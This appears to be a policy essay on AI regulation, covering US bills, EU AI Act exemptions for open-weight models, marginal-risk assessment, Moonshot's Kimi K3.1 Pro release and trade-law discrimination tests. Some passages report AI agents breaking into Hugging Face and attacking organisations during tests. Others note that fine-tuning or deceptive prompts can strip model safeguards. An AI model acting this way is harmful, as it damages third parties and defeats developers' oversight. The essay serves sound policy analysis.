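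The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agent used an unreleased OpenAI model, and the breach began during an internal test. The bill covers only systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have applied to this breach. This is strong evidence that the bill is under-inclusive, because the breach posed the risk that the bill addresses.

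Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would regulate AI companies according to their market value. A company worth at least $1 billion would need approval from Congress to operate, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A market-value test would cover a rich laboratory with no sales, which a revenue test would miss. But the proposal doesn't define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a bank that builds its own fraud detector would need a charter. Without that definition, the objection about giants that barely use AI applies in full, and it extends to small firms that barely use AI.

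### Anthropic's draft and the start-ups

Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would need to register but would not need a licence.

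David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that month that the draft's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cover start-ups. He would be right if compute were the only condition, because some start-ups can afford a training run of that size, which costs roughly $10 million.

The objection's success therefore depends on whether the duties are also limited to large companies. Anthropic recommends the 10²⁵ compute threshold for large developers. Its earlier *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would also exempt start-ups through a threshold for annual revenue or total research spending. With such a condition, the lower compute threshold would mainly cover more models from companies that are already large. Under the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold, a start-up could pay for a hundred such training runs before the heavier duties applied.

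A spending test, unlike a revenue test, would cover a start-up that was spending billions from investors. Sacks's objection has little force for such a company because, although new, it is well funded.

The lack of licensing for evaluators creates a different kind of inequality. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Stanciuc that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Two developers with equally dangerous models could then have the same legal duty but face checks of different strictness, depending on which evaluator each chose. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part because its wording was "not precise enough".

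### Incumbents and followers

Critics of wide rules often argue that such rules protect established companies, which can afford compliance departments. Those who object to narrow rules reply that these punish the most successful companies and exempt fast followers. Both claims have some evidence behind them, and people tend to make the one that serves their own interests.

Many compliance costs are fixed, which supports the first claim. Suppose, for illustration, that a licensed assessment costs $20 million a year. A company at the FRONTIER Act's top spending threshold spends about $3.3 billion a year on developing AI, so the assessment adds 0.6% to that. It adds 6% for a company at the middle threshold and 40% for a start-up that spends $50 million a year. A rule that required the assessment from all three would favour the largest.

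Some existing AI rules ignore company size. California's AB 2013 requires both start-ups and frontier laboratories to publish summaries of their training data, as the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) points out. The complaint that rules ignore size fits that law better than the FRONTIER Act, whose lightest duties start at training runs costing about $100 million. In the Office of Congressman Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Representative Scott Franklin praised the act for covering only a "handful of companies" and not start-ups.

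Large companies also cite the burden on small ones. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include some of the largest technology companies, said at a panel on 1 December that inconsistent state rules could be especially costly for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That is plausible, but a company that sells in all fifty states has the most to gain from a single national rule. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed increase in AI adoption, so the estimate is not evidence about small firms' costs.

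The FRONTIER Act's revenue condition is the best evidence for the claim that narrow rules punish success. If two companies have each spent $12 billion on AI, and one has earned $6 billion and the other $4 billion, only the first needs a licensed assessor. This difference has no obvious connection to danger. But the added burden is small, at 0.6% of development spending, and a close follower that has spent $1 billion still needs a framework and an annual audit if it has modest revenue. The fully exempt followers are those that stay below 10²⁶ operations.

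Delays could hurt a leading company much more than fees would. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that might include a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor. If a company were six months ahead of its rivals, a 90-day wait that applied only to that company would remove about half of its lead. Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A company that has already slowed down has a commercial interest in a law that makes its competitors do the same, although the law might still be a good idea.

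The two complaints therefore call for different exemptions. Fixed costs burden small companies most, so legislators have reason to reduce their paperwork and fees. A leader subject to a waiting period loses its advantage if equally capable rivals are exempt, so the wait should apply to every developer with a comparable model. It could still be harder on a start-up that needs to release a product before its money runs out. Legislators could speed up the review for such companies instead of exempting them.

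## Exemptions for open-weight models

Some legislators exempt AI developers because they are small. The EU's AI Act also exempts some developers, of any size, because they publish their models for anyone to download and change. This exemption mostly covers paperwork and doesn't apply to models that pose systemic risk. Developers of the strongest open-weight models therefore have the same legal duties as their closed competitors, but can't carry out all of them once a model is published.

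### What the AI Act excuses

The act has separate rules for models and for systems, which are products built on a model, such as a chatbot or a tool that ranks job applicants. Article 2(12) exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk, banned, or covered by the requirement to tell people they are dealing with AI. Nearly all the act's duties for systems apply to those three groups, so the exemption removes very little.

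Article 53(2) exempts providers of qualifying general-purpose models from keeping technical documentation for the authorities and from preparing information for companies that build on the model. Article 54(6) exempts those outside the EU from appointing a representative inside it. To qualify, a provider must use a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page. It must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. An open-weight model can fail to qualify, for example if its licence forbids commercial use.

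| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Excused | Due |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Excused | Due |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign providers | Excused | Due |
| Copyright policy and summary of training data | Due | Due |
| Cooperation with the authorities | Due | Due |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Not due for any model | Due |

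Providers of open-weight models still need a copyright policy and a data summary because, according to Recital 104 in the act's preamble, published weights don't reveal which texts a developer used or whether it respected copyright. The exemptions don't cover models with systemic risk, which the act presumes when a model uses more than 10²⁵ operations in training. The recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 104*, says that transparency and an open licence are not sufficient grounds for excusing such a model from the act's obligations. That seems right, because publishing a model's parameters doesn't make it less able to help with a cyberattack. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that providers of these models must notify the Commission and take steps on safety and security even if the models are open-source.

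### Paperwork and safety

The act's exceptions don't excuse open-weight developers from any safety duty that a closed competitor would have. The duty to evaluate a model for dangerous abilities applies only above the systemic-risk threshold, where it covers open and closed models alike.

The act exempts providers from submitting technical documentation even when the information in it isn't public. That documentation covers training methods, energy use and training compute, and a provider can keep all of these secret and still qualify. An exemption limited to public information would be easy to justify, since officials could download it themselves.

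Training compute is the most important omission, because officials use it to decide whether a model poses systemic risk. Many recent open-weight models use only some of their parameters for each token. If such a model uses 55 billion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens, the usual formula gives 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Unlike a closed developer, an open-source developer would not have to document that figure, although officials could ask for it. The act could fix this by granting the exception only to developers who publish their training compute.

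The exemption from appointing an EU representative also needs another justification, because publishing a model's weights doesn't give officials anyone to contact. One might be that it spares volunteers abroad the cost of a representative.

An exemption from safety duties would need a much stronger justification. Its defenders would have to show that publishing a model makes it less dangerous, or that the benefits of openness outweigh the added danger.

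### Are open and closed models comparable?

In the steelmakers' case, the judges used the rule's purpose to decide which industries were comparable. By that test, a published model is in a different situation from a secret one if the rule exists to inform officials and customers. If the rule exists to prevent misuse, two models with the same abilities can be used for the same crimes, so they are comparable unless openness itself changes the danger.

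*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) identifies five ways open models differ from closed ones. More people can access them, users can alter them and run them on their own computers, and the developer cannot withdraw them or see what people do with them.

The same features bring large benefits. A hospital can process patient records without sending them to an AI company. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings and repeat an experiment years later, by which time a company might have retired a hosted model. Outsiders can check a developer's claims about safety, and start-ups can build on a model they could not afford to train. Kapoor and colleagues note some limits. For example, researchers who study bias often need the training data as well as the weights.

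*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues for treating open models more strictly. It was written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, which itself publishes open models. It argues that a given capability should count as dangerous at a lower level when the weights are open. A hosted service can reduce some of the risk by filtering requests and banning users, but an open model has to be judged by the most that a skilled attacker could get out of it after retraining.

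Tse and colleagues report that retraining a model on a small number of harmful examples can undo its safety training. Further training on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated even the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. An expert team that removes the safeguards can then post the altered model online for people who lack the skills to remove them.

Still, the largest models are hard to run. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 35 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. A criminal could rent the chips, but this costs money and the company renting them out might notice. Closed models are also less secure than they look, because users can bypass their safeguards with deceptive prompts, and customers who pay to fine-tune a hosted model can sometimes remove its safeguards.

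The comparison also depends on the kind of harm. The framework doesn't cover the danger of a model escaping human control, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open release makes this worse. A legislator concerned with that danger therefore has little reason to treat open models more strictly or more leniently than closed ones.

### Measuring the added risk

The usual way to judge how much danger a release adds is to estimate its marginal risk, which is the difference between the risk with the release and the risk without it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that experts broadly agreed on this approach. Kapoor and colleagues divide it into six steps:

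1. Name the threat, who would carry it out and what resources they have.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They found that six of seven earlier studies of misuse had skipped or only partly completed some of these steps. In their own analysis, they found a low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools to do this and defenders could use the models too. They found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, because open image models could run on a laptop or phone and let people with no skill make pictures of someone they knew.

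OpenAI made a comparison of this kind before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. But other open-weight models already performed about as well as gpt-oss-120b, so the release added little on this test.

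The added risk from an open release depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose 1,000 criminals want help from a model. A closed model helps 50 of them before its owner bans them, whereas an equally capable open model would help 600. Compared with the closed model, the open release helps 550 more criminals. But if another developer published an equally capable open model last month, the new release helps almost nobody who couldn't already get help.

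A law that set duties by marginal risk alone would create a problem for equal treatment. The first developer to publish a dangerous model would have heavy duties and the second would have almost none, even if their models were identical. The difference has an objective reason, since stopping the second release would prevent little harm. But if two developers both planned to publish next week, each could argue that its own release would add no risk because the other model would be available anyway.

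Small increases in risk can also add up. If each of ten releases raises attackers' success rate by two percentage points, the total increase is 20 points, though no single release looks important. Officials therefore also need a fixed limit on how much risk they will accept. The marginal-risk method doesn't provide that limit or weigh the risk against the benefits of openness, and Kapoor and colleagues add that it can't account for unforeseen threats.

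### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Moonshot found that this training steadily improved the model's ability to attack software, though nobody had set out to teach it hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced the improvement to security material in its general coding data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both from the version it planned to publish.

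Moonshot then measured the effect with its own test, which used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. Constantin (2026) gives the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Possible baseline | Its score | Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 81% |
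|---|---|---|
| The same model without the removal | 90.5% | 9.5 points lower |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 4.7 points lower |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous open model | 33.3% | 47.7 points higher |

The release greatly increased the capabilities an attacker could download compared with Kimi K3, but it may have added almost nothing compared with DeepSeek's model. The released model and DeepSeek's might still succeed at different tasks, and an attacker could use both. The removal doubled the released model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, which is a real improvement, but an attacker with many possible targets may need only one success.

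Moonshot justified the release by comparing it with closed models. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* quotes the company as saying it did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier reports that Moonshot said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot also argued that open models help more organisations find flaws in their own software, including old programs that nobody else checks.

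The argument about defenders is reasonable, but the comparison with closed models is a weak justification. Criminals can't use all the capabilities of a closed model with safeguards, so publishing a slightly weaker model without a way to enforce safeguards can still add a lot of risk.

This baseline also rises with every new closed model. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The testers had disabled the model's safeguards, and the network had no security team to respond. An open-weight developer could publish a model with the same ability in 2027 and still comply with Moonshot's principle if closed models had advanced further by then.

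It is also unclear how long the reduction will last. Tse and colleagues call data filtering one of the most durable defences, because retraining can't restore a skill the model never learned. But the evidence for this comes from models whose developers filtered the data from the start, whereas Moonshot seems to have filtered only the later stages. An attacker can also supply the missing information while using the model. Researchers could test how durable the reduction is by training the public weights on security material and measuring how much of the 9.5 points the model regains.

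### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the release of the first public closed model with at least the same score as a major open model and the day the open model's weights became public. The gap was roughly two to six months for several leading releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before Kimi's weights. By 3 December, with no better open model available, the gap had grown to 93 days. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

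Other estimates are mostly similar. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average lag of four months from January 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. *How far behind are open models?* analysed 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Public tests may understate the gap if developers of open models train towards the questions.

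An overall score can also hide a larger gap in a dangerous skill. In government tests published by NIST, the US standards agency, Kimi K3 completed on average 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. So Moonshot had a good argument in July that its open model was well behind on hacking, even though the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The jump from 33% to 81% on Moonshot's own test suggests that this argument was much weaker by October.

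If open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, safety duties that apply only to closed models will delay misuse but won't prevent it. The delay is still useful because software companies can use it to fix flaws. But a closed developer could fairly complain about spending millions on safeguards if a rival could release an equally capable open-weight model without safeguards a few months later.

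Criminals already use open models. The security company CrowdStrike found that hackers used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries, Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates.

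Price may matter as much as ability. The testing company Vals found that DeepSeek's model completed 73% of tasks in simulated network attacks, compared with 81% for Daybreak, an OpenAI model available only to trusted partners. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with another OpenAI model, according to the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. These results don't show how many real attacks would have failed without open models, since hackers also misuse closed ones, but they make the low marginal risk that Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 look out of date.

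### When the same duty is not equal

Open-weight developers can also complain that a law treats them too much like other developers, because some safety duties are written for developers that still control their models.

| Duty | Developer that hosts its model | Developer that has published the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous abilities | Can test the service as customers will use it | Should also test altered versions without safeguards |
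| Watch for misuse | Can see requests, though not always their purpose | Sees only its own service, unless other hosts cooperate |
| Report incidents | Can report what it sees and what others tell it | Depends mostly on what others tell it |
| Correct a flaw | Can update the model for everyone | Can offer a new version that users may ignore |
| Shut the model down | Can switch off its service | Can't switch off downloaded copies |

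California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to fully shut down the models it covered. Open-weight developers cannot shut down copies that others have downloaded, so applying the duty to those copies would in effect have banned open release of these models. Legislators therefore limited the duty to models and derivatives under the developer's control. Open developers could then have complied, but shutting down their own copies of a dangerous model would have left thousands of downloaded copies running, whereas a closed developer could have shut down every authorised copy.

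The best reply to the complaint that open-weight developers can't meet some duties is that this inability is part of the risk. Developers choose to publish their weights, knowing they can't take them back. A factory isn't excused from containing a toxic gas just because nobody can collect the gas once it's released. If officials need to be able to stop a model because it could help kill thousands of people, a release that makes stopping it impossible is a reason for more caution.

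This reply works only for models that are dangerous enough to need a shutdown. SB 1047 selected models by compute and cost, so it could have required shutdown capability for a harmless one. Banning the open release of such a model would sacrifice privacy, research and competition without preventing serious harm. Proportionality also requires officials to ask whether a less drastic measure would protect people equally well.

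A fairer law would set the level of protection and let developers reach it in different ways. The EU's 2009 emissions directive similarly let small plants leave the carbon market if they faced equivalent measures. A hosted service could rely partly on monitoring and account bans. An open-weight developer would have to do more before release, such as filtering its training data, testing the model after experts had tried to remove its safeguards, and giving software companies early access so they could fix flaws. If these steps didn't make the model safe enough, the developer could still offer it as a hosted service, as Alibaba did when it withheld the weights of its latest Qwen model.

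Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. The company let selected security partners test the model first, warned organisations about the flaws it had found, and published the weights in August. Epoch AI reported in late October that the model could turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks. The early access gave defenders time to repair flaws the partners had already found, but it couldn't protect them from flaws discovered after the release, when Z.AI no longer controlled the model.

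## Foreign developers and rules that depend on origin

Many of the leading open-weight developers, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.AI, are Chinese, while the strongest closed models mostly come from American companies. An AI rule can therefore treat foreign developers differently in three ways:

- It can name a country, like a ban on Chinese models.
- It can use neutral wording but burden mostly foreign companies, as American developers could say of the EU's compute threshold.
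- It can cover foreign developers on paper but miss them in practice, because they fall below its threshold or officials can't reach them.

The European Commission's 2000 guidance on precaution warned only against arbitrary distinctions by origin, so a rule that names a country needs a good reason but isn't automatically unfair. A rule that doesn't mention origin is harder to judge, because its text doesn't show who will bear the burden. The detailed test for such rules in international trade law comes from a dispute about cigarettes.

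### Clove and menthol cigarettes

In 2009 the United States banned cigarettes with any characterising flavour except tobacco or menthol, aiming to reduce smoking among young people. Nearly all imported clove cigarettes came from Indonesia, while American companies made most of the menthol cigarettes sold in the country. Indonesia complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the WTO Appellate Body ruled in its favour in *US – Clove Cigarettes* (2012).

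The case turned on Article 2.1 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. The article applies to technical regulations, which are mandatory rules about a product's characteristics or the way companies make it. A regulation that doesn't mention origin still breaches the article if three things are true:

1. The imported and domestic products are "like", meaning that they compete closely.
2. The regulation worsens the competitive position of the imports, as a group, compared with the like domestic products as a group.
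3. The harm to imports does not stem exclusively from a legitimate regulatory distinction, which has to be even-handed.

The United States argued that millions of Americans smoked menthol cigarettes to satisfy an addiction, whereas people smoked clove cigarettes mostly to experiment or on social occasions. The appeal judges replied that both contain nicotine and can serve either use. Young people starting to smoke would readily replace one with the other, and this was enough to make the two "like" products, even if many adults would not switch.

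The law clearly harmed imports, since it banned clove cigarettes but allowed menthols, which had about 26% of the market. American producers made at least 94% of the cigarettes sold in the United States each year from 2000 to 2009.

The third condition decided the case. Flavoured cigarettes attract young people because the flavour masks the harshness of tobacco. Menthol does this too, so the exempt menthol cigarettes had the same characteristic that justified the ban. The United States said that banning menthols would burden hospitals with people in withdrawal and create a black market. The judges doubted this, because the addictive ingredient is nicotine and smokers could still have bought ordinary cigarettes.

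European steelmakers had made a similar argument about paper mills, but the judges in their case never answered it. The trade judges did look for a reason that explained both the ban and the exemption, and found none. They added that a government may try to keep the cost of its regulations down, as long as it does not discriminate against imports in doing so.

### Comparing by competition or by purpose

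In the steelmakers' case, the European judges compared industries by whether they contributed to the problem that the law addressed, and held that competition could not be decisive. In the cigarette case, the WTO Appellate Body instead compared products by whether they compete, correcting a panel that had relied on the law's health purpose. Laws often have several purposes, so judges who pick one may get an arbitrary result. If they exclude a competing product from the comparison because of the law's purpose, they also never examine how the law treats it. Under the Appellate Body's test, health risks count in choosing what to compare only if they affect competition, for example because shoppers avoid a toxic product.

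Trade lawyers disagreed about the ruling. *Questions on Impact of Cloves on GATT National Treatment* (2012), a trade law blog commentary, observed that likeness was now about competition, not a product's content or the law's purpose. Howse (2012), in *More from Rob Howse on the Clove Cigarettes Case*, defended the test as a balance between the right to regulate and the wish to limit trade barriers. His defence seems reasonable, because the law's purpose still matters at the third step, where the government must explain its distinction.

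The choice still affects which AI models a court would compare. A chatbot and a model trained only on DNA don't compete for customers, so trade law would probably not compare them even if both could help someone make a weapon. The European test could treat them as comparable because they share that risk. Two general-purpose chatbots that compete closely would be "like products" under trade law even if only one was dangerous, and the danger would have to justify any difference in treatment.

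### Which trade rules could reach an AI model

Article 2.1 covers only products, so it is unsettled whether it applies to AI models. A model inside a phone is part of a product, but a model that customers use through a website looks more like a service. A downloaded file of parameters could be either. Services have their own WTO agreement, the General Agreement on Trade in Services, which requires each country to treat foreign suppliers at least as well as domestic ones, but only in the sectors that country has listed.

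Even if a model counts as a product, many AI duties may not be technical regulations. A limit on what a model can do would describe a product's characteristics, and a rule about training might describe a production method. But a duty to publish a safety framework or report incidents applies to the company, so entity-based regulation could fall outside the article. An older provision, Article III:4 of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, covers any rule that affects the sale or use of imported products. It might apply more broadly, but it has a separate list of exceptions.

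Only governments can bring WTO cases, so OpenAI could not sue the EU there. The appeal system also stopped working in December 2019, after the United States blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body. The cigarette ruling is therefore more useful for judging whether an AI rule is fair than for predicting who would win a lawsuit.

### Do the EU's thresholds single out American companies?

The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations doesn't depend on a developer's nationality. But American companies train many of the largest models, so they could argue that the threshold discriminates de facto in favour of European developers.

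The first condition is easy to meet, since American and European general-purpose models compete for the same customers. The second depends on the share of each group's models that are above the threshold, not just the number. Suppose that American companies offer 40 general-purpose models in the EU, 20 of them above the threshold, and European companies offer 10, with 5 above it. American models make up 80% of those subject to the heavier duties, but half of each group is subject to them, so the threshold does not disadvantage American models as a group. If only 1 of the 10 European models were above the threshold, the complaint would be much stronger. The list of covered models that Article 52 requires the Commission to publish could provide the real numbers.

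France's Mistral, the main European company to consider, signed the EU's voluntary code of practice alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The code's safety chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk, but a signature doesn't prove that a company has such a model. The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025) reports that Mistral also joined more than 45 companies that asked in July 2025 for a two-year delay to the act. Meta and Alphabet had already called the code unworkable. European companies evidently saw the rules as a burden on themselves as well as on their American competitors.

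The EU also has a good answer on the third condition. The threshold is the same for Mistral as for OpenAI, and it is based on a fact that has some connection to danger. An American company's best reply would be to copy Indonesia's argument and find a European model below the threshold with the same dangerous abilities as an American one above it. The Commission could then designate the European model. If it repeatedly refused without a reason, those refusals would be evidence of discrimination, because trade judges look at how a measure operates as well as its wording.

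Changing the threshold could also raise discrimination concerns. If the Commission raised it, as France and Germany wanted in 2025, it could defend a number that matched the state of the art. A number just above the largest European model would be much harder to defend, even though the rule would still apply to all developers, wherever they are based.

### The Commission's requests in August 2026

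The Commission's first use of its powers over model developers gives some evidence of how it applies the rules. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. In one, the Commission asked companies, including developers of some of the world's most advanced models, about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

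AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* reports that the Commission did not name the recipients of its requests, which were a preliminary step before a possible investigation. Arab48 reported in October that Chinese companies were among the recipients. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Their models had attacked other organisations during tests.

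The range of recipients shows that the Commission doesn't question only American companies. It is weak evidence of which developers are above 10²⁵ operations, because developers below that threshold must also publish a training-data summary. The Commission's criterion for the second set was fair, since a missing summary reflects a company's conduct and not where it is based. Penalties will be a harder test of equal treatment, because a European and an American company with similar breaches should get similar fines.

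### Chinese developers and California's law

The wording of California's SB 53 does not exempt foreign developers. According to Mondaq, the laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. SB 53 might still miss a foreign developer that does not meet its compute threshold or revenue test, and enforcing a state law abroad is difficult.

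Kimi K3 shows why the compute threshold matters. The Wire China (2026) reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters, but this total doesn't determine its training compute, because such models usually use only a few per cent of their parameters for each token. Suppose Moonshot trained K3 on 30 trillion tokens, which is a guess. By the usual formula, training would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations if the model used 56 billion parameters per token (2% of the total), and California's threshold of 10²⁶ if it used 560 billion (20%). On these assumptions, K3 could easily be above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

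| Developer | Revenue above $500 million a year? | A model above 10²⁶ operations? | Duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Yes, if the whole group counts | Uncertain | All or none |
| Moonshot | Uncertain | Uncertain, and Kimi K3 may be below | All, basic or none |
| DeepSeek | Uncertain, and companies with the same owner count too | Uncertain | All, basic or none |

Alibaba's online shops bring in far more than $500 million a year, so its AI team would exceed SB 53's revenue threshold if it belonged to the same corporate group. But Alibaba, like any large American company, has no duties under the law unless it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

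The gap still matters because these models are close to the frontier. Sharma (2026) notes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that independent measures put Kimi K3 within one generation of the leading American models. But the gap comes from using compute as a proxy, which also leaves out efficient American models.

### What a state can enforce abroad

Suppose Moonshot is above both of California's thresholds and doesn't publish a safety framework. California's attorney general could ask an American court for a penalty of up to $1 million. The court would first have to decide that it has jurisdiction over Moonshot, which is easier to show for a company that does business in California. To collect the penalty, the state would then have to look for Moonshot's money or property in the United States, because courts in other countries generally don't collect a foreign government's fines.

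Alibaba does a lot of business with American companies, which gives a court something to seize. A developer that only publishes free model files might have no assets or income in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models but have never paid a Chinese developer for them. Moonshot might be easier to reach, because Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* says that Kimi K3's licence requires any company with more than $20 million in yearly revenue that offers the model as a service to sign a separate agreement. If American companies paid Moonshot under such agreements, a court might be able to intercept the payments.

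The EU has stronger tools. Besides demanding information and imposing fines, the Commission can get access to models for testing and order corrective measures, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. Fortune (2026) named DeepSeek and OpenAI as examples of companies the EU's AI Office would monitor. But a corrective order would not affect copies of a model that users had already downloaded.

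An American developer could not use the cigarette ruling to complain that its Chinese rivals escape regulation, because trade law protects imports from worse treatment and does not stop a government from being stricter with its own companies. The general principle of non-discrimination still applies. California would have to give the practical answer that regulating the companies it can reach prevents some harm, as the EU's carbon market did even though it left out most chemical plants.

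California could do more by imposing duties on American companies that host large models for paying customers. For example, it could require a host to test a model itself if the developer hadn't published an adequate safety report. The duty would apply to American and foreign models alike, and the state could enforce it at home. According to Just Security, Microsoft states in its documentation that models it doesn't sell directly, which include Chinese open-weight ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". A hosting duty would still not cover companies that run a downloaded model on their own computers.

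### A ban on Chinese models in sensitive work

Some American politicians want rules that name China. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published the results of a seven-month investigation. The chairs compare Chinese models with Huawei's and ZTE's telephone equipment, which spread through American networks because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

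The chairs made 12 recommendations. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that these would prohibit Chinese-developed models in government systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. Federal civilian agencies already exclude DeepSeek's technology. Under the proposals, most private companies could still use Chinese models.

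Companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash have come to rely on Chinese AI models. IANS reports that Airbnb's customised version of Alibaba's Qwen handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families. DoorDash estimated that replacing one of these, which is part of a larger system, could take six months.

A rule that names China is openly discriminatory, so the part of the cigarette test about even-handed regulatory distinctions would not apply. The United States would instead point to the national security exceptions in trade agreements and the exclusion of goods that a government buys for its own use. Those arguments are strongest for the government's own systems. A ban inside a private power company would have to rely on the security exception alone.

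Limits on government purchasing are also easier to defend under American constitutional law than a general ban. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution warned that banning models that anyone can download might conflict with the constitutional protection of speech, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. He preferred setting procurement rules and publishing findings about security risks.

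### Reasons about China and reasons about the model

The case for the ban combines dangers that come from the developer's country with dangers that come from the model itself, and the two kinds require different evidence.

| Reason | What it depends on | How officials could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese state could obtain users' data | Where the model runs and who runs it | Inspect the servers and network traffic |
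| Chinese law could force the developer to help the state | The developer's country | Examine laws, ownership and intelligence reports |
| China could cut off the supply | Reliance on future versions | Measure how long replacement would take |
| The model has weak safeguards, security flaws or political bias | The model | Test it |
| The model helps people hack | The model | Test it |

The risk of exposing data to China is a good reason to ban a chatbot that sends conversations there, but a poor reason to ban a downloaded model running on American servers. The committees themselves accepted that running models in the United States substantially reduces this risk.

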